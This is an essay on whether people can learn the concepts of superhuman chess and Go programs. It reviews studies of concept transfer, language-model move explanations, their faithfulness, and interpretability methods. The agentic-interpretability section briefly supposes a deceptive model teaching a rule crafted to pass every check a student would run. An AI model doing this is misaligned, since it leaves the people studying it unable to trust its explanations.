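With thousands of numbers to choose from and far fewer points to separate, this approach will almost always find some v that satisfies the condition, even if it reflects an accident of those particular lines. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a way to discard any v that was meaningless.

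### Teaching a younger AlphaZero

The researchers filtered the candidate concepts by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the finished program's moves in the example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples, adjusting its move probabilities towards the finished program's, and then tested it on others. If it improved on those, the examples had something in common that a learner could pick up. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

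Another filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from human games, and found the main directions in which the network's activity varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild v as a mixture of those directions. A concept counted as novel if the directions from AlphaZero's games matched v more closely than those from human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

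The filter discarded 97.6% of the candidates, but many of these were probably not concepts at all, and others may have needed more examples or a better student. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved easy to pass on, so their success is little evidence of whether people could learn the rest.

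The student's success also doesn't guarantee that people can learn the same idea. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that has the same design as the finished one and had already learned much of what it knows. It may need only a few examples to learn an idea that a person could not learn even from a thousand. The novelty filter is also an indirect test of what grandmasters know, because they may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

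### Four grandmasters

The study's players were four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each player first solved a set of positions without help, then studied more positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. AlphaZero can't put a concept into words, so the players had only its moves to learn from. Each player saw a few dozen positions in all.

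All four players did better after the lesson than before it, although some improved much more than others. A player who found the right move for the wrong reason got no credit. This makes lucky guesses less likely to affect the scores, but it means somebody had to judge which reasons were right.

The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the players had learned nothing and the two sets of positions were equally hard, each player's chance of doing better the second time would have been less than one half, because ties were also possible. The chance of all four improving would have been less than one in sixteen. This is respectable evidence for such a small study, though not overwhelming.

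A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players might have improved because they had got used to the format, or because the later positions were easier. They might also have learned something true but very general, such as that AlphaZero's answer is often a move they would normally dismiss. Researchers could test these explanations by having similar players study the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, picked without regard to any concept. If those players improved as much, the particular concepts would not explain the improvement.

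In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that machines can guide discovery and teaching at the highest human level. They also call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems about right. The study did not test whether the players remembered the concepts months later, won more games because of them, or could state them in words.

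### Bishop to g5

In one of the study's examples, White uses an extra move to change Black's position permanently. White's ninth move, bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking the bishop with the pawn move h6. The bishop will usually have to move again, which seems to waste time, but Black's pawn can't move back. It no longer guards the square g6, and on h6 it may become a target.

A player who has seen this example might learn one of three different things from it.

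The players might simply remember the move. Whenever the same opening came up, they would put the bishop on g5 on move nine and play that move as well as AlphaZero does. If Black chose a different eighth move, they would have to find a reply themselves.

Players might instead develop an intuition. After enough examples, provoking a pawn to advance starts to look attractive in positions they haven't seen before, and they are right more often than before. Strong players know a great deal through this kind of intuition.

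Players might also grasp a principle, which includes knowing when provoking the pawn move is bad. The pawn move can help Black too. If Black has castled on that side, it gives the king an escape square, which can prevent a checkmate along the back row. Someone who understands why the provocation works could tell that it is good in one position and pointless in a nearly identical one, and could explain why to a club player who had seen none of the examples.

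Each of these would raise a player's score, so researchers need tests that distinguish them. Testing players on new positions separates memory from the other two. Pairs of positions that differ in one important detail are a good test of whether a player knows the limits of an idea, though a player with very well-trained intuition might also pass. A test that requires the player to teach someone else using only words is harder to pass by intuition alone.

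Schut and colleagues tested their players on new positions, so remembered moves can't explain the improvement. The players' reasons had to be right too, so they had probably learned more than a vague preference for odd-looking moves. But a player can give the right reason for one move without knowing the rule that connects a dozen such moves, so the results fit sharper intuition at least as well as they fit knowledge of a principle.

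A grandmaster who can use a program's concept correctly in new positions, even if only by intuition, has partly understood it, which is evidence that the concept isn't alien to human thought. But that intuition could be as hard to put into words as the network's weights. Learning the concept doesn't produce an explanation unless someone can then say what it is.

### Professional Go after 2016

The evidence from Go covers far more people, but with much less control over what they learned. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to rate the quality of each. Decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became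 more common, and became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues think this novelty may partly explain the improvement.

A move can be new in the record of human games and still be copied from a program. For example, a professional might find a move with a program at home and play it in a tournament the next day.

Human players have certainly copied some of the programs' moves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, on joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. During its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, rediscovered the joseki that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and that they have become the norm in top competitions. He also says that players now regard a shoulder hit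 like move 37 as reasonable.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing a superhuman program's reasoning processes seemed to improve human decisions, whereas seeing only its moves did not. The study measured the gap in quality between the moves professionals chose and the moves the program would have chosen, which should shrink if people learn from the program.

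The "reasoning" that Go programs can show consists of the moves they searched, each move's estimated chance of winning and the predicted continuation, rather than reasons in words. A player who wonders why an obvious alternative fails can use this display to follow the refutation move by move. That is close to Christiano's idea of getting answers on request. However, players who can run a strong program at home also get much more practice with it than players who can only read its published games, so the improvement may have come from the number of examples as well as the kind of information.

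*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies from 2025 on the variety of play. One linked AI to players converging on fewer patterns. Another found that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled down. These findings are compatible with the increase in novelty, because if every professional adopts the same new sequence, play becomes less varied even though it is more novel compared with the past.

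The narrower range of openings doesn't show whether players copied the programs' moves or understood them. Copying would reduce variety, but people who understand something also tend to agree about it. Nearly everyone who knows the method for king and rook against king uses it, and this doesn't mean they learned it by rote. How well professionals play after a game leaves their prepared lines would be better evidence.

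### Unsettled boards

Cerioli and colleagues studied the middle of the game, where preparation helps less. They asked how much professionals now leave unsettled on the board and whether programs had changed this.

They describe each position as a network of groups of stones and contested areas. To see which of these depend on one another, they have KataGo estimate who will end up owning each point on the board. They then add a stone at a random empty point and see how the estimates change. If the prospects of two groups repeatedly shift together, or in opposite directions, the groups are linked. The strength of the link between i and j is

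w(i, j) = e^(−d/L₀) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between them, and L₀ is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, so the first factor weakens links between distant parts of the board. Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in expected ownership. The E terms account for features such as how close a group is to capture and the size of a contested area. The width of the board is 19.

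The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths, which grows when many parts are strongly linked at once. For example, if four groups have links of strength 1, the tension is 1 when they form two separate pairs and 3 when every group is linked to every other, because one move can then affect all four.

The researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves and tracked this total in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for every four years. The total was fairly stable until it began to rise around 2008. It was highest between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its earlier level. Since 2016, professionals have come close to the tension levels of Leela Zero, a public Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, though Leela Zero keeps slightly more tension on the board at the peak.

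Cerioli and colleagues take this as a sign that players learned from AI to avoid simplifying positions too early. The timing only partly supports this interpretation. They point out that the rise began around the time of early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Something else may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may have strengthened it.

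Tension isn't a measure of skill either. Random moves produce more of it than professional play does, and beginners produce even more, because they fight over every stone and leave weak groups everywhere. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, so its rise among professionals is hard to attribute to a general improvement in play.

Copying where programs place their stones doesn't explain the rise in tension well. A varied collection of tournament programs tended to play further from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals do. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three counts. When researchers generated games with the programs' placement habits but no planning, the tension was low. Professionals seem to have learned something about how moves in different parts of the board work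 together.

That sounds more like intuition or understanding than like a copied opening, because tension is highest around move 90, by which time most games have left prepared sequences. But if the new corner sequences leave more groups unsettled, tension would be higher at move 90 even if professionals had learned nothing about the middle of the game. Researchers could check this by having one program play on from move 40 in old and new professional games. If its continuations of the new games were more tense than those of the old ones, by about as much as in the original games, the openings would be enough to explain the change.

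The study's figures on mistakes don't settle whether professionals copied the programs' moves or learned something more general from them. The researchers counted a move as a mistake if KataGo rated it at least three points worse than the best one, and looked only at positions where both sides still had a real chance of winning. Professionals since 2016 made almost no such mistakes in the first 40 moves. The rate was about 5–10% between moves 80 and 150, and approached 15% near move 180. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but later positions are also more complicated, and players are tired and short of time when they reach them. Showing what players learned from programs would require the same figures for professionals before 2016. If mistakes had become rarer only in the opening, copying would be the best explanation, but if they had also become rarer at move 120, players must have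 learned something that carries over to positions they hadn't studied with a program.

### How much has been passed on

People who expect to understand the winning strategy can point out that every serious attempt to teach players something from these programs has had some success. The concepts in the grandmasters' study came from inside the network and were chosen because human games did not seem to contain them. World champions still improved at using them after a short lesson with no verbal explanation. They would presumably have learned more with more time and teachers who could explain the ideas. Go professionals improved too, although the best of them had already studied the game full time for decades.

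People who think the weights are the shortest account can accept all of this, because a heavy tail still lets players improve a little at a time. They would add that if a few principles explained most of the difference, somebody should have learned them by now, since professionals have had strong programs to study for nearly a decade and still can't compete with them. Cerioli and colleagues found that in contested positions, professionals made mistakes on 4.4% of moves and programs on 2.1%. They used KataGo to identify the mistakes, which may favour programs that work in a similar way.

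This last argument is weaker than it looks because, as Filan noted, a program can do more computation than a human player, even one who knows everything the program knows. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that professionals settle weak groups early partly to keep the position simple enough to think about. Such a player might understand that leaving the groups alone is better and still be right to settle them.

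One way to reduce this problem is to remove the search. Without tree search, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has a lower Lichess rating than leading grandmasters. So at least for that network, much of the program's advantage over the best human players comes from calculation during the game, and the gap in strength greatly overstates how much people have failed to learn. Grandmasters may still lack some of the network's knowledge, because they calculate too and may reach the same level with different knowledge. To compare them directly, researchers could give both a few seconds to judge positions in which calculation doesn't help. The positions where the network is right and the grandmasters are wrong would show what remains to be taught, and researchers could use them for the next lesson.

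## Whether explanations in words are true to the machine

Grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from, but researchers now use language models to explain chess and Go moves in words. Such an explanation may be false about the board. It may also be unfaithful, meaning that it is true about the board but has nothing to do with how the program chose the move.

### Ideas that carry over to other positions

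In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether the idea behind an explanation holds in new positions. They call the idea a motif and require a language model to write it as a short program that returns true or false for any position. One example of a motif is "The player to move is ahead in material."

They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept an advantage worth about one pawn and another move gave most or all of it away. Stockfish 18, the strongest current chess program, then played on from each move in several ways. This produced three groups of positions:

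- positions after the best move in which the player still has the advantage
- positions after the weaker move
- "nearby negatives", which follow the best move but in which the player has thrown the advantage away with a later mistake

A good motif is true in the first group and false in the other two. The language model sees four positions from each of the first two groups and none from the third, the nearby negatives. Press and Golubev then test its motif on eight new positions from each group, and the score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

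In one example, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker one is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positions that follow the best move from those that follow the weaker one. But the pawn is still on d6 after a later mistake has lost the advantage, so the advantage can't consist of having that pawn there. If the motif were right for all eight positions in each of the first two groups and wrong for all eight nearby negatives, its shares of correct answers would be 100%, 100% and 0%, and it would score 0.

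Current language models do badly when researchers simply ask them for motifs. Eight of them had an average score of 0.079, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored lowest, at 0.031. One of its motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the same models build up a stock of motifs in advance:

1. The researchers collect 200,000 positions from online games, half of them good for the player to move and half bad.
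2. A language model proposes a motif.
3. A program runs the motif on the positions. "Ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The program discards any motif with a gap of one point or less.
4. It also discards a motif that largely repeats an earlier one, unless the new one has the larger gap and can replace it.
5. The language model sees the results and proposes another motif, for 100 rounds in all.

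To explain a particular move, BinProp compares positions that follow it with positions that follow the alternative. A motif's fit is how often it is true after the move or how often it is false after the alternative, whichever is lower. BinProp multiplies the fit by the gap, picks the three motifs with the highest results, and has a language model put them into ordinary sentences.

This ranking can favour a generally useful idea over the one that matters most in the position. In an invented example, "ahead in material" has a fit of 0.2 for some move, while a motif about an exposed king has a fit of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1. Multiplying fit by gap gives about 0.11 for material and 0.09 for the exposed king, so material ranks first.

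BinProp raised the average score from 0.079 to 0.235 and improved the results of all eight models. Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest, 0.296. That is still low, since coin-toss guesses would average about 0.35. Such guesses get roughly half of each group right, whereas a sensible motif that holds in only two of the eight good positions can't score more than 0.25, even if it is never wrong elsewhere. The score therefore penalizes ideas that apply only occasionally, and it is more useful for comparing motifs than for judging how much of a move's merit they explain.

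Other evidence suggests that the score does track something about chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, with one weight for each motif, much as the 2016 Stockfish added up its features. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (the correlation was 0.66). Fifteen chess masters compared BinProp's explanations with those that the models gave when asked directly. They chose BinProp's in 60% of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error puts the figure anywhere from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. When two masters judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time.

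Some of the motifs cover several possible reasons. One of Fable 5's can be true because the player has a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, so someone who learns only that the motif holds doesn't know which of these is the reason. Nineteen of Fable 5's twenty motifs combine several ideas. But Claude Opus 5 scored almost as well, 0.291, with two thirds of its motifs concerning one idea each, so Fable 5's combined motifs are weak evidence that a winning strategy consists of many small reasons.

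BinProp also improved every model's scores in Go, where Fable 5 again did best, with 0.314. The motifs include ideas that Go players already have, such as comparing how many stones each side has in groups close to capture. Language models can therefore state some familiar principles precisely enough to test, but the motifs don't show whether KataGo also relies on ideas that players don't have.

### Why a move is better and how a program found it

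Press and Golubev say they measure how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. BinProp never examines Stockfish's network or search tree, and it would explain a move the same way if someone had picked that move at random. Its explanation of a move can therefore be excellent without accurately describing how any program chose it.

Unlike BinProp, an earlier method called Concept-Guided Chess Commentary looks inside a network. It uses probes on Leela Chess Zero's network to rank 21 concepts, and a language model writes a commentary based on the top five. For a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov, the commentary pointed to a centralised knight. BinProp's explanation combined material balance, king safety and attacking pressure, and scored much higher. Over all 100 positions, the commentary method scored 0.051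 with the same language model.

This doesn't make BinProp's account truer to Leela. The score rewards ideas that are right about chess, as Stockfish judges it. If Leela's network did favour the move because it centralises a knight, the faithful explanation would be the one with the low score. (The probes alone don't establish that either.)

Expert players mostly want to know about the position. In an interview in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who co-wrote a book about AlphaZero's games, discusses DecodeChess, a tool that turns Stockfish's analysis into sentences. He calls it "hit-or-miss" because one very good insight comes with about fifty irrelevant ones. All fifty could be true, but the tool has no way to identify the insight that decides the game.

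Sadler has engines play many games from the same position, varying the conditions, until he can see a pattern, such as one side having to exchange queens. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues had asked for this kind of help in *Domain-Level Explainability* (2020). They wanted projections of what would happen next and answers to what-if questions, in terms an expert already uses. They thought a simplified model of a superhuman strategy was unlikely to preserve the strategy. Sadler avoids that problem because he uses the full program to answer every what-if question and simplifies only afterwards. But his conclusions are his own reading of the games, and another grandmaster might read them differently.

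Sadler also passes on a story from Peter Heine Nielsen, who worked for the world champion Magnus Carlsen. Carlsen's team took an idea that AlphaZero favored and guessed that it would also favor another, which Sadler had never seen it play. The team had turned AlphaZero's moves into a general idea and applied it to a new case. The story doesn't include a check of whether AlphaZero would have favored the new idea, so it doesn't show whether the team had understood AlphaZero.

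### Sound moves with wrong reasons

A language model that plays Go itself might be better placed to explain its moves, since the same network produces both the moves and the explanations. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, LoGos, in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*. They first trained a general language model on KataGo's analyses of some ten million positions, 100,000 human comments on games, and worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They then had it write out its reasoning before each move, and rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurately estimating the chance of winning.

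On 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a version of KataGo that imitates professionals and top amateurs.

Strong amateur players then checked 226 of its answers and judged 218 of the moves sound. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, they found 121 correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong. LoGos sometimes misused Go's technical terms, which number more than 600. Other explanations were too vague to be wrong, such as saying that an opening move establishes "strong positional influence".

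This is unsurprising, because no part of the training reward depended on whether the explanation was correct. Still, working through candidate moves in writing probably helps the model choose, even if some of what it writes about them is false. In the first stage of training, Ma and colleagues used examples that compare several candidates, with likely continuations, before choosing one. When they replaced these with examples that only name a move, the smaller version of LoGos stayed below 50% on the test instead of reaching 88%.

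*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) looked more closely at two of the terms. A move is atari if it leaves an enemy group with only one adjacent empty point, so the group can be captured on the next turn. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it locally, which lets the player keep the initiative. Atari is often sente, but not if the opponent gains more by giving up the threatened stones and playing elsewhere.

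The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position of each pair, a certain move is atari and about as good as the best alternative. In the second, the moved stone gives the enemy group another empty point, so the same move is no longer atari and is a serious mistake. By KataGo's estimate, the move wins 48% of the time on average in the first position and less than 5% in the second.

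A version of LoGos with extra training on Go terms labelled both positions correctly in 14.6% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In 58.1% of the pairs, it labelled the move atari in both positions, as if it were responding to the general look of a threatened group without counting the empty points.

The model's labels also correlated with its preferences. In the second positions, where the move is a mistake, the model preferred that move to the better alternative 90.8% of the time when it had wrongly labelled the move atari, and 50% of the time when it hadn't. These figures cover only cases in which the model clearly favoured one of the two moves, which works out at about 65 positions with the wrong label and 22 with the right one. Chen and colleagues tested a single model and didn't establish that the label causes the preference.

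If it does, "I played there because it was atari" would be false about the board but a faithful explanation of the machine's bad move, the reverse of what BinProp can offer. A Go teacher would reject it, but an engineer trying to find out why the model goes wrong would want it. So a count of incorrect explanations, such as Ma and colleagues' 37, can't show how many of them are unfaithful.

### Learning by conversation

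A person who can question a model at length has more information than a single explanation provides. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people learn a model's concepts by talking with it, as a student does with a tutor. The model would keep track of what the person knows, offer examples, set quizzes and change its approach when the person got stuck. The paper's example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero based on a language model. It could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then design puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

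This would go further than the grandmasters' lesson with AlphaZero. It would also go beyond inventing new words for machine concepts, because the conversation could establish what a new word means to a particular person.

Kim and colleagues test whether a student has learned the machine's concept by having the student predict whether it applies to new positions, then comparing the predictions with the true answers. If nobody can obtain the true answers, the researchers would instead use results, such as whether the student's rating goes up.

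A major advantage of the test is that nobody has to trust the model's explanation. Suppose the model explains its moves as attempts to provoke pawn moves near the king, when its choices actually depend on which side controls the centre. A student who believes this explanation will predict badly in positions where the two considerations favour different moves, and the error will lead to a low score.

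However, it will show up only if the test includes such positions, and a test of normal games would have missed KataGo's trouble with rings. A deceptive model could teach a rule that works on every case the student is likely to check. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit deceptive models, and recommend examining the network directly when the stakes are high.

An honest model can also mislead people. Kim and colleagues point out that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, just as native speakers can form correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. They hope a person's questions can help the model identify its own habits. They also suggest that researchers talk with a model while changing its internal activity, somewhat as surgeons talk with patients during brain surgery, to compare its answers with the effects of the change.

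The programs that play best, such as KataGo, don't produce language, so a separate language model would have to explain their moves. That model could read KataGo's search results and use KataGo to analyze other moves, but it would have no special insight into KataGo's weights. Like Sadler, it would be studying the program from the outside, though it could do so for much longer.

### Words inside a language model

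Whether a model can report its reasons depends partly on whether those reasons are in a form it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a form in several of Anthropic's Claude models. They developed a technique that improves on the logit lens, the tool that revealed Leela's forgotten puzzles. It starts from an average:

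J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the network's activity at layer ℓ, and h_final is its activity at the last layer, just before it picks a word. The fraction measures how a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final, at the same point in the text or later. The researchers average it over a thousand texts. Multiplying the activity at a layer by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for words gives a ranked list of the words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, even if it doesn't say them this time.

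In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that need an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are causal evidence that the word names a step the model uses.

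About 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity, but they carry much of what matters for this kind of reasoning. The researchers located the middle step by a different method and split its pattern into a part that corresponds to words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the word part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in only 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the word patterns later on.

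However, these patterns are not involved in most of what a language model does, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" inside the model with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. In other experiments, the researchers suppressed the strongest word patterns altogether. The model's accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions.

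Suppressing the patterns did much less harm on mathematical word problems when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so written reasoning can partly replace the patterns. But the written steps may still leave out something that affected the answer.

The lists include only concepts whose name is a single item in the model's vocabulary. They don't show how the concepts relate to each other, so "spider, legs, eight" could belong to several different thoughts. People also can't make sense of some of the lists.

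If these findings carry over to games, the steps of a deliberate calculation should be easier to put into words than an instant judgement of shape. Top Go players who say that a move "felt right" may be reporting the same division in themselves. Researchers can't apply the technique directly to KataGo, which doesn't use words, but they could apply it to LoGos. If the pattern for "atari" appeared before LoGos chose a bad move, and removing it made LoGos choose a better one, that would be the causal evidence that Chen and colleagues lack.

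### Strategies delivered as code or proof

A machine can also produce a result that people can check without relying on its descriptions of itself. Google DeepMind described one such system, FunSearch, in December 2023. A language model writes many short programs, another program runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the language model as examples to improve on.

One problem FunSearch worked on was to choose as many points as possible from a grid so that no three lie on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. On a three-by-three grid, the most anyone can choose is four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the best known solution had 496. FunSearch produced a program that finds 512. Anyone can check this, because any two points determine the third point on their line. A computer only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never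 in the set.

The program is short enough to read. It gives each point a priority, then adds points to the set in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. A reader can follow every step and still not see why those priorities work so well. In a related problem, though, the researchers noticed a symmetry when they read the code, and they used it to narrow the search and get a better result. Reading the code taught them something about the mathematics, but it didn't explain the language model that wrote the code.

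AlphaEvolve, a more general system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing resources on average. Google's engineers preferred the rule to a neural network trained by trial and error because the rule performed better and because people can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

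Proofs can be checked even more strictly. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system whose training builds on AlphaZero's, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. In 2024 it proved the answers to three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. We can be certain of the results without understanding AlphaProof's network. But a verified proof can be as hard to follow as an endgame table, and even a clear one may leave out what people want to know. For example, Nash proved that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy without showing what it is.

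In these cases people wanted the product, so they didn't need an explanation of the network. A Go network produces one move at a time, so people need it again for the next position. To get the same benefit in Go, a system like AlphaEvolve would have to write a complete player in readable code. That program would almost certainly choose different moves from KataGo's in many positions, so it would fail Filan's second test and wouldn't explain KataGo. The question would then be whether any winning strategy can be written in a form people can follow, rather than whether they can understand this particular network.

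Code doesn't guarantee a favourable answer to that question. If the program got its strength from a table of ten million fitted numbers, it would effectively be a neural network. If it relied on an enormous search, like the 2016 Stockfish, the readable code might explain little of why it won. But if a few thousand lines that a professional could read were enough to beat the best human players with little search, it would be hard to keep believing that the rules of good Go have a heavy tail.
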